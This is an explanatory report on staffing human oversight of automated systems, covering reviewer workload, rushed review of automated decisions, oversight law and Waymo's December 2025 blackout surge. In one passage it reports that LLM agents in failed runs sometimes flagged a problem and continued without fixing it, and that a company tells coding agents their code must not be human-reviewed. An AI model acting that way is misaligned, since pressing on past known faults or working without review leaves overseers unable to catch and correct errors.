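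In Hart's experiment, busier operators did better at searching for targets and destroying them, but their interventions made it harder for the automation to track targets. A team that wants to set a limit on how busy its operators get would do better to measure how their detection of known faults changes as they get busier in its own operation.

### Too little to do

Hart mainly studied what prolonged idleness does to a supervisor, and the results are the strongest reason not to treat free time as a safety measure in itself. The operators worked with an automated planner on a long mission to search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. They were bored and spent most of the time distracted. The share of time they gave the mission their full attention fell from hour to hour. Hart mentions the Northwest Airlines crew who flew 150 miles past their destination in 2009 as an example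 of the same problem among professionals.

This seems to contradict the finding that people detect failures very efficiently when watching is their only task. Duration may explain the difference, since participants in the flight simulation worked in 30-minute sessions with 16 faults every ten minutes. A supervisor on a long, quiet mission watches for hours and may have nothing to detect. If so, removing other tasks helps only for a while, and people hired purely to watch will be fully effective only early in their shift.

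But low workload did not always lower performance. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload. The best performers gave the mission more of their attention. Some concentrated extremely hard, and others shifted their attention to and from the mission in a way that kept them engaged. A few people can evidently stay attentive unaided, but planners cannot assume that everyone on the night shift can.

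The counter-evidence therefore applies more to idle time than to time filled with work that can be interrupted. The on-call engineers described earlier had ordinary work they could drop, and Toyota's team leaders trained newcomers between calls.

### Whether two watchers are better than one

Adding a second watcher increases the chance that someone is free when an alert arrives. Suppose one analyst is busy 70% of the time, and a colleague joins to share the same work, so that each is busy 35% of the time. With random arrivals and the usual variation in task length, the chance that both are busy when an alert arrives is about 18%, compared with 70% when the analyst worked alone.

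The objection, as with a second reviewer, is that each watcher may become less careful by relying on the other. Psychologists call a related effect social loafing, and Whetten and colleagues list it among the known ways groups lose efficiency. The flight simulation can be read as an extreme case, with the computer as the other watcher, because participants became less careful about gauges that the computer was already checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that teams as well as individuals are prone to accept a wrong recommendation from a machine, so working in a team does not remove the problem.

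Suppose one person alone misses 20% of faults (again illustrative). Two such people who miss faults independently would both miss only 4%. The pair would do no better than one person if having a partner made each so careless that they missed about 45%. That is a large deterioration, so loafing on its own will usually reduce the benefit of a second watcher without cancelling it. In the explosives experiment, people with a partner each answered more questions than people without one, although friends who work together for 20 minutes may behave differently from strangers who share a desk for a year.

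The more serious danger is that both people miss a fault for the same reason. If one fault in ten is invisible to both, because they use the same screen or are caught up in the same emergency, adding more watchers of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 10%. At the Norfolk Southern desk, a second analyst would probably have taken over one of the three absolute alerts. By June 2024 the company had put two people on duty and was aiming for three, according to the Los Angeles Times. The extra staff will help most if one of them is assigned to read the quiet alerts while the others handle the loud ones.

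Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. In the explosives experiment, pairs in which one person concentrated on the mine-sweeping robots found more mines (a correlation of 0.89). Part of this correlation comes from how specialisation was measured, though, because a pair that barely used those robots would score low on specialisation and also find few mines.

### Giving free time a job

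A designer who has secured free time for staff must still decide how they will use it. The worst choice is to tell them to stay alert. It is better to assign an active check, in which they look at a specific thing at a set time and record an answer. At the railway desk, the analyst could have checked all unopened alerts every 15 minutes. This would have found the Salem alert by 8:28, 24 minutes before the train reached the next detector, but it would have helped only if the rules had also let the analyst stop a train on a single suspicious reading. Passing any alert left unopened for five minutes to a second person would have served the same purpose with less effort.

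Checks should also cover some cases in which the automation has reported nothing, because the failures that matter most are those that trigger no warning. Supervisors should spend more of these checks looking than intervening. Hart's operators sometimes made the automation perform worse by keeping themselves busy with it, and a bored supervisor creates a different hazard by adjusting a process that is running well.

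Rotation deals with the decline in attention over a shift. Hart's hourly measurements suggest moving people off pure monitoring after an hour or so, although no experiment here establishes the best interval. The person can rotate between desks, or the task can rotate between person and machine. Parasuraman and colleagues tried the second arrangement in a separate experiment. One of three tasks ran automatically for ten minutes and then returned to the participant, and the cycle repeated four times. People performed some of the other tasks better while they were relieved of one, and they showed no lasting loss when they took it back. During the automatic periods they noticed only between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities that the researchers had introduced into the automated task, which is a reason to keep such periods short. (Regular manual work also guards against the loss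 of skill through disuse.)

Test anomalies are the most direct way to help people notice faults in a machine that almost never fails. The organisation inserts artificial faults into the stream, records whether people catch them, and tells people immediately when they miss one. In the flight simulation, a missed fault went away, so participants could not learn what they had overlooked.

In the same experiment, when the rate of misses stayed constant, people watched no better with seven misses per block than with two, so adding more tests is unlikely to be enough. An irregular schedule, with several tests in one hour and then none for a day, is closer to the condition in which people stayed attentive. The test faults should also vary in kind, or watchers will learn to recognise the test instead of the problem. There must be a reliable way to withdraw a test before anyone stops a real train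 because of it.

All of this uses some of the capacity it protects. Ten three-minute tests in an eight-hour shift would take half an hour of a reviewer's time, or about 6% of the shift. On a desk that is already 90% busy, that would raise utilisation to 96%, and by the waiting formula the average wait for genuine cases would be more than two and a half times as long. An organisation with no slack therefore cannot test whether its reviewers are still paying attention without making genuine cases wait much longer.

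## Time to question an automated decision

Many organisations do not rely on someone noticing a fault. They send some of the software's decisions to a person for approval and count on that person to refuse the bad ones. Whether this can work depends first on a simple limit, which Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, puts in roughly this form:

decisions to review × time per review ≤ review capacity

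Review capacity is the number of reviewer hours available in a period for checking automated decisions at the required depth. A team can always close more cases by spending less time on each, so the figure is of little use until someone has defined a proper review and measured how long it takes.

### Twenty reviewers and 2,000 cases

Suppose, for illustration, that software refers 2,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes, so the reviews take 200 hours a day. If each reviewer has seven working hours a day after breaks and meetings, the work requires 29 people with every minute booked, or 36 at 80% utilisation. The square-root rule with b = 1 gives 34, so 36 is not excessive for this load.

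Now suppose the organisation has 20 reviewers. Together they have 140 hours, or 4.2 minutes per case, with no spare time for a difficult one. If the team closes every case by the end of the day, reviews will average 4.2 minutes even if nobody chose that limit, and the daily report will show 2,000 cases referred and 2,000 closed.

The damage depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume diminishing returns, where each further minute of review catches a fixed share of the remaining detectable errors. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong and every two minutes of review catches half of the remaining errors. Reviewers would then miss 12 or 13 errors a day with six-minute reviews and 23 with 4.2-minute reviews, so the team's 30% cut in review time would nearly double the errors that get through.

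That may overstate how well the short review works. If reviewers spend the first two of six minutes opening and reading the file, and still find seven in eight errors in the other four, cutting the review to 4.2 minutes removes almost half of the time they have to find errors. They then miss 32 errors.

### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who is neither careless nor too trusting would still check less as the queue grows, so a hurried review isn't necessarily a sign of either fault.

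In their model the reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it is wrong, and decides how long to spend on it. Each hour of checking has a cost, θ, because every other task in the queue has to wait. It also has a benefit, which at the start of the check is the draft's risk of error multiplied by κ, the rate at which review removes that risk, and by K, the loss if an error escapes. Checking is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the cost, so there is a lowest risk that justifies starting:

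risk that triggers a check = θ / (κK)

A reviewer who starts checking a draft should stop when the remaining risk of error has fallen to the level that triggers a check, because the next minute is then better spent elsewhere. Every draft they check is therefore left with that level of risk.

In the paper's illustration, the number of tasks stays the same but risky drafts become more common. They need more checking and cause more rework, which lengthens the queue and raises the cost of the reviewer's time. The trigger rises from about 11% to 33%. Putting the paper's settings into its formula gives these review times:

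| Estimated chance that the draft is wrong | Review time when risky drafts are less common | Review time when they are more common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 19 min | none |
| 40% | 40 min | 6 min |
| 80% | 60 min | 27 min |

A draft with a one in five chance of being wrong gets a 19-minute check when utilisation is 50% and no check when it is 62%. Most managers would probably regard 62% as comfortable.

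The model uses invented settings and assumes that reviewers can judge risk at a glance, which is doubtful with fluent text. It is useful because it separates two causes of weak review. Training people to distrust the software may help with the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found, but it does nothing about the delay that each careful check adds to the queue.

In the model, K includes harm to customers and legal exposure. A reviewer whose targets count only closed cases has reason to use a much smaller K, and will then check too little even on a quiet day. Requiring a minimum review for certain kinds of case takes the decision about how much to check away from the reviewer, but the organisation must then provide the hours for it.

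### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence that shorter reviews are worse comes from the United States Patent Office, which checks human work. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that the office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

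The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. From GS-7 to GS-14, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis allowed for experience. The average grant rate across the office was 68%. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so the rise was not simply due to promoted examiners getting better inventions.

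Examiners also relied less on obviousness, the most time-consuming ground for rejection, which usually requires finding several earlier publications and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. Its share of all rejections fell by about five percentage points. The additional patents also appear to have been weaker. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where examiners have more resources per application, those approved by examiners at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to be patented in both places than those approved at GS-7.

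Besides reducing examiners' time, promotion to the two highest steps lets them sign off their own work, so they might grant more because nobody is checking. But grants also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Grants then tended to fall as examiners spent years in the same grade, and jumped at the next promotion. That pattern fits examiners learning to use the time they have, then losing some of it when promoted. The researchers do not rule out that supervisors also relaxed their checks informally.

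The direction of the error matters as much as its size to anyone staffing a review desk. Hurried examiners erred towards granting applications, because the law presumes an application is valid unless the examiner shows otherwise, and a rejection needs written reasons while a grant needs practically none. When time is short, decisions drift towards the outcome that takes less work to justify, which on an automated review desk is normally the software's recommendation.

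Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the GS-7 time allowance would result in 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year nationwide. But these examiners had hours for each case and no machine recommending an answer, so the effect will not be the same size in a six-minute review.

### Approvals without comment

Software companies provide more recent evidence, because their systems record who reviewed what. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers each submitted an average of 21.2 code changes a month before the drive to double output, and later 44.3. The number of reviewers grew far more slowly, and people reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

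The remaining reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on roughly three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment about doubled, so almost all of the extra load went into the lightest kind of review. Meanwhile, the share of changes checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

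Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Three commented reviews a month is also too few to suggest that reviewers had run out of hours. They were developers with their own code to write, so other work probably displaced review, much as it does in the model when θ rises.

The company's overall delay figures could easily have led a manager to think that turnaround had recovered, even though carefully reviewed changes still took longer than they used to. Before the increase, one in ten of the changes that received a review with comments took longer than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because a growing share of changes bypassed this kind of review.

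The thinning of review at this company is well documented, but its consequences are still uncertain, and the evidence of harm is weaker than in the patent study. The share of reversed changes did not rise. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for changes overall, but the records do not show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers elsewhere are coping with the same problem, warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped review.

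### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers can end up signing automated decisions without examining them. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared the treatment with the diagnosis. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director signed about 60,000 denials in a month. A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 cases took ten seconds.

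At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, which one doctor could do in about three weeks. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours and need more than 100 doctors working full time for the two months. A shortage of a few reviewers doesn't explain a gap that large. Cigna had designed the process so that a doctor's approval took almost no time, and extra doctors would have made no difference unless it had also changed what it asked them to do.

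Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reports. This defence has some force. If a plan plainly does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file may have nothing to add, and the speed of a denial does not prove that it was wrong. A congressional letter to the company said that about 80% of certain denials are overturned, but according to ProPublica that figure concerned prior authorisations (requests for approval before treatment), not PxDx claims. The defence does less to explain why a doctor signed at all, since the signature adds only the appearance of medical judgement if the code comparison settles the matter.

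The courts have not settled the dispute. Members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California in July 2023, alleging that it had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue and dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. By the time of the parties' joint stipulation of 24 August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to coordinate the questioning of witnesses with a similar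 case in Connecticut.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

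Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. Naito observes that such oversight rules presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. A buyer can partly fill the gap by asking the supplier to state the expected review time in the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires the user to follow.

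The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

UK data protection law gives people additional safeguards when a significant decision about them is made without meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that a reviewer's part must be active, not token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated. The guidance does not specify how many minutes a review should take, so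 each organisation has to define adequate review for itself. Records of time per case and of overturned decisions are the obvious evidence that it has done so.

### When there are not enough reviewers

The team of 20 is 60 hours a day short. The organisation can hire more reviewers, refer fewer cases, slow the automation down, or stop claiming that people review the decisions. If it does none of these, it is in effect choosing to give reviewers only 4.2 minutes per case.

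Hiring 16 more people solves the problem as long as the volume stays constant. Naito's main result is that hiring is a poor defence against steady growth. If the load rises by 30% a year, 36 reviewers go from 80% busy to fully booked in less than 11 months. Doubling the team delays that point by only 2.6 years, because the load keeps compounding. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time before the original 36 are fully booked, without any hiring.

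Naito's argument is meant for places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and academic journals. It applies less to a hospital, whose caseload depends on its patients. The 30% figure is an assumption, and the model is not calibrated to any real institution. But a company that keeps automating new kinds of decisions can itself create this sort of growth, and would be wise to approve the reviewers at the same time as the automation.

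Referring fewer cases lets reviewers spend their time where errors are most likely. Twenty reviewers can give 1,400 cases a full six minutes each if the other 600 go through unreviewed. If those 600 are chosen at random, about 39 of the day's 100 errors get through, compared with 23 when reviewers hurry through all 2,000 cases. If the software can pick 600 cases that contain only five errors, 17 get through. With these figures, selecting cases by risk is better than hurrying only if the skipped cases contain fewer than about 12 errors.

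An organisation can find out whether selecting cases works better than hurrying by reviewing a random sample of the cases it skips. Reviewing fifty a day would take five hours. In 20 working days the reviewers would find about 18 errors if selection were no better than hurrying, and about seven if it were as good as in the example. Without such a sample, the organisation depends on the software to flag its own mistakes, and the software will not flag those to which it assigned high confidence.

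Slowing the automation keeps reviews thorough but causes delays. Some institutions already limit how much they take in. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two submissions a month. For patents, Frakes and Wasserman have proposed both giving examiners more time and limiting repeat applications for the same invention.

An organisation that runs the software itself can limit the number of decisions it releases to what its reviewers can handle. With 20 reviewers, this would leave 600 cases a day waiting, and after a five-day week the backlog would be more than two full days' work for the whole team. This makes sense for a temporary peak, or where the intake can also fall. It is a bad choice where the delay itself causes harm, as with an emergency payment. One advantage of a queue is that everyone can see it, whereas a hurried review looks the same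 in the records as a careful one.

The last choice is to admit that nobody is reviewing the decisions. Some software companies go further and forbid review. According to *Level Up!*, StrongDM instructs its coding agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Whether or not that is wise, it is clear, and it forces the company to depend on tests and other safeguards that do not require a careful reader. A less drastic version, which He and colleagues recommend, is to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that nobody has looked at. For decisions about people, the admission may bring legal duties, such as giving them a way to contest the result. The UK guidance suggests that organisations could not avoid these duties by keeping a nominal reviewer.

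### Authority to say no

More time for review helps only if the reviewer can change the outcome. Otherwise, longer reviews only produce a better record of uncorrected errors. Even if the Norfolk Southern analyst had seen the Salem alert in time, the rules would not have required anyone to stop the train. Permission to overrule the software also does little good if the reviewer must first persuade the person whose target depends on the decision.

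Something similar happens with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so someone with time to read it could have found that evidence. In 31%, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the fault. This shows that a system can detect a problem and still continue without fixing it. An AI model classified the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often a warning prevents one.

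Formal authority to overturn a decision can also be worthless if the schedule leaves no time to use it. Suppose approving a decision takes one click, but overturning it takes an extra 15 minutes because the reviewer must write reasons and inform the people affected. If one in ten of the 2,000 decisions deserves to be overturned, that adds 50 hours a day. The 36 reviewers, who seemed to have a fifth of their time free, are then 99% busy. Under that pressure they will find reasons to agree with the software, as the patent examiners found reasons to grant. The time allowed for a review therefore has to include the work of overturning a decision, and the organisation should base its staffing on the number of decisions that ought to be overturned. It can estimate that number by having experts recheck a sample without any time limit.

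## When automation asks for help everywhere at once

A team staffed for an ordinary day's cases will be overwhelmed when one event sends it hundreds at the same moment. Such a surge, a sudden rise in demand in which many cases share one cause, can happen without automation, as when a storm fills an insurer's phone lines. Automation makes surges steeper because its copies behave alike. When human drivers reach a dark traffic light, each decides what to do, and most get through without help. But a thousand cars running the same software apply the same test of whether to proceed, and if that test rules out proceeding at a dark light, they will all stop and request help.

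Under these conditions a large team loses most of its advantage, because the thin margin in the square-root staffing rule depends on cases being independent. A pool that serves several cities can still help with a local event, since its staff can switch from the quiet cities to the troubled one, but not with a faulty software update that reaches every city on the same night.

### A thousand cars with the same question

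A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis might rely on remote assistance, meaning people at a distance who answer questions from automated vehicles or machines. In this illustrative example, each car sends a question every ten hours, and each answer takes one minute. The fleet then sends 100 questions an hour, which is less than two people's work. With four people on the desk, the formulas used earlier give an average wait of about three seconds. The four are busy 42% of the time, so a manager might reasonably wonder whether the desk needs all of them.

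Then the power fails in part of the city, and 300 of the cars each start sending a help request every ten minutes. They send 1,800 requests an hour and the other 700 cars send 70, which is enough work for about 31 people. With the square-root margin added, the desk needs 37 people, nine times its ordinary shift.

If only the usual four staff are there, the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new questions. After ten minutes, more than 150 cars are standing still. If the outage goes on and staff take questions in order, the queue levels off at about 360 cars, each waiting an hour and a half. About 90 of those cars are nowhere near the blackout and are waiting for answers to ordinary questions.

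### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The power cut in San Francisco began with a fire at a substation and affected about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. It started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, according to answers it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

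Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the car first requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for the answer. This worked for most of the afternoon, and Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm, nearly four hours after the power failed, requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and cars stood waiting at intersections. The sun had just set, which may have contributed, but Waymo's filing does not explain the timing.

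The city's side of the evening is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed together with the emergency management, fire and police departments. Combining the two filings gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
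| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests exceed their usual volume |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends service |
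| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue. The blackout had overloaded both the queue of cars waiting for answers and the phone line for reporting the resulting problems. Waymo also attributed the slow hotline to the surge in requests, according to the hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when five hotline calls took dispatchers 38 minutes and brought no effective response, according to the city's filing.

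City records contain 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city considers the total an undercount because its staff put more urgent work ahead of writing reports. It also acknowledges that it cannot clearly separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout. Calls to 911 ran about 40% above average, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

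Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give regulators its own figures, citing trade secrets. Waymo released some of them three weeks later. Its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The figure also counts stops, not cars, so several accounts are wrong to claim that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo told KQED that its roadside teams and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

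### Too few people, or no connection?

The evidence favours Waymo's account, in which the cars' requests queued because there were too few people to answer them. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* offers a different explanation, that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network went down, in which case extra staff would not have helped. But the requests reached Waymo in unusual numbers, which a general loss of connection would have prevented. Local gaps in coverage may still have made things worse.

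In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspects that companies also have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests strictly in order wastes answers in a jam like that, because a car at the back can't use its permission to proceed until the car in front has moved. By then the situation may have changed enough for it to ask again.

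Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone-operator simulations described earlier, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Both argue for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

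The requirements should be tied to fleet size because the staff needed for a surge can grow faster than the margin for ordinary ups and downs. When a fleet grows tenfold, that margin grows only about threefold, so the desk looks more efficient as the fleet grows. But if the same event can still stop the same share of the cars, the staff needed for a surge grow tenfold.

### Forty-three cars to one person

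Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, well above the 12 to 16 robots at the top of the range for people who control them. The comparison is loose because Waymo's agents only answer requests and do not watch the cars.

The Human Progress commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle nearly everything themselves. That is a fair inference for an ordinary day, because 70 people can give each car an average of at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour. But the ratio doesn't show whether 70 agents are enough in a blackout, which depends on how often the cars request help then and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*,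 from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing numbers matter. If each answer takes one minute, 70 agents would all be busy if each of the 829 cars asked for help about once every 12 minutes. If each answer takes four minutes, one request per car about every 47 minutes would keep them all busy. The agents also served other cities, and the figure of 70 dates from two months after the blackout.

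A fixed ratio would be a crude remedy. According to the same commentary, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. For the illustrative fleet of 1,000, that ratio would put 333 people on duty, though even the surge needs only 37.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo told the commission that it had since made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the city hearing in March, the company said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reported that its representative could not say how many people it had hired for surges. Waymo also said in its filing that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's rulemaking.

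California has responded mainly with new rules. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Operators must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic orders that keep robotaxis out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* notes that the rules also expand the reporting of immobilised vehicles, which should make it easier to see how large the next surge is. The 30-second rule would have spared the dispatchers their 53 minutes on hold. It does less to shorten the wait for a car to be moved, because an operator can answer at once and still have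 no free agent or tow truck.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo cars jammed streets again. Dozens got stuck in traffic around the Presidio after the Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion, so the jam did not test the changes for blackouts. The mayor wrote to the state that manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A congressman then proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

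### More people to answer

Extra staff are the most flexible response because people can handle questions that nobody predicted. In the illustrative fleet, the desk needs 33 more people, and more than half of the affected cars stop within the first ten minutes. An on-call reserve that starts within half an hour would arrive after the jam had formed, and it is expensive to keep for so rare an event. Staff who are already on shift and doing something they can interrupt, such as training, are much more useful.

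Waymo's head of product management told the city hearing that the company analyses demand and can increase remote assistance to match. On 20 December that assistance either ran out or came too late. Extra staff also can't help if the connection fails, and they can give wrong answers. The report from Senator Markey's office cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Agents will be in a hurry when 300 cars are waiting for help, whether or not that was a factor in this case.

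### A default that needs no answer

A machine needs fewer people if it can do something safe when nobody answers its request for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that it requires its trucks to stay safe if no specialist responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. The principle is sound, but Aurora was describing its design rather than reporting test results.

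Waymo's cars also waited by default. Waiting is cautious for one car on a quiet street but dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at intersections. Smith argues that stopping in a live lane, where a human driver would not stop, should not count as reaching a safe state. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection and that less human involvement would be safer.

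He may be right about dark signals, but a car that pulls over by default ends the trip at the kerb, and one that proceeds without confirmation may make mistakes an agent would have caught. Waymo introduced confirmations out of caution in its early deployment and is now cutting them back. Judging that decision requires knowing how often an agent's answer has stopped a car from doing something wrong.

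Defaults also fail when there is no room to carry them out. On 4 July there was often nowhere to pull over, and one disabled Waymo left a line of others waiting behind it, as SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes.

### One decision for many cars

Nearly all of the 300 cars in the example need an answer to the same question. Suppose someone decides once, for all of them, that the signals in this district are dark and that cars should treat them as four-way stops. If that settles nine questions in ten, the load drops from 31 people's work to just over four, and seven people could do what would otherwise take 37. Waymo's new way of marking a blackout region works on this principle.

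Someone first has to notice that the questions have a common cause, which is easy if someone is tracking how many arrive each minute. The illustrative fleet normally sends fewer than two questions a minute. An alert set at ten a minute would go off by chance about once in ten weeks, but in the surge it would go off within the first minute.

Group decisions require additional software, and one mistake can affect many cars. If agents wrongly wave a car through in one of every 1,000 answers, about two such mistakes occur each hour during the surge. A wrong group decision could cause 1,800. The cases may also be less alike than they look. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some San Francisco intersections that night, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may drive into the path of traffic that the officer has just released. Group decisions therefore need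 exceptions that still go to a person, and an expiry time so that cars don't go on treating signals as dark after the power returns.

### Taking the fleet off the road early

Koopman's remedy is the simplest. Waymo's vehicles each average about 0.8 rides an hour, by its February figures, so suspending all 829 at 5:00 instead of 5:55 would have meant roughly 600 fewer rides. Suspending at 2:20, when firefighters first had to move a car, would have meant about 2,400 fewer. These losses are small compared with a delayed ambulance, although the company could not have known at 2:20 how the evening would go. Waymo has suspended service in other conditions, including flooded roads and highway construction zones in 2026, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. A regulator can also order a withdrawal. The DMV ordered the company off the state's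 freeways in November, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Suspending the robotaxis also hurt passengers, because the blackout had disrupted the city's trains and left fewer other ways home. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events may work for a while but is not a permanent solution, because janitors and emergency room technicians still have to travel.

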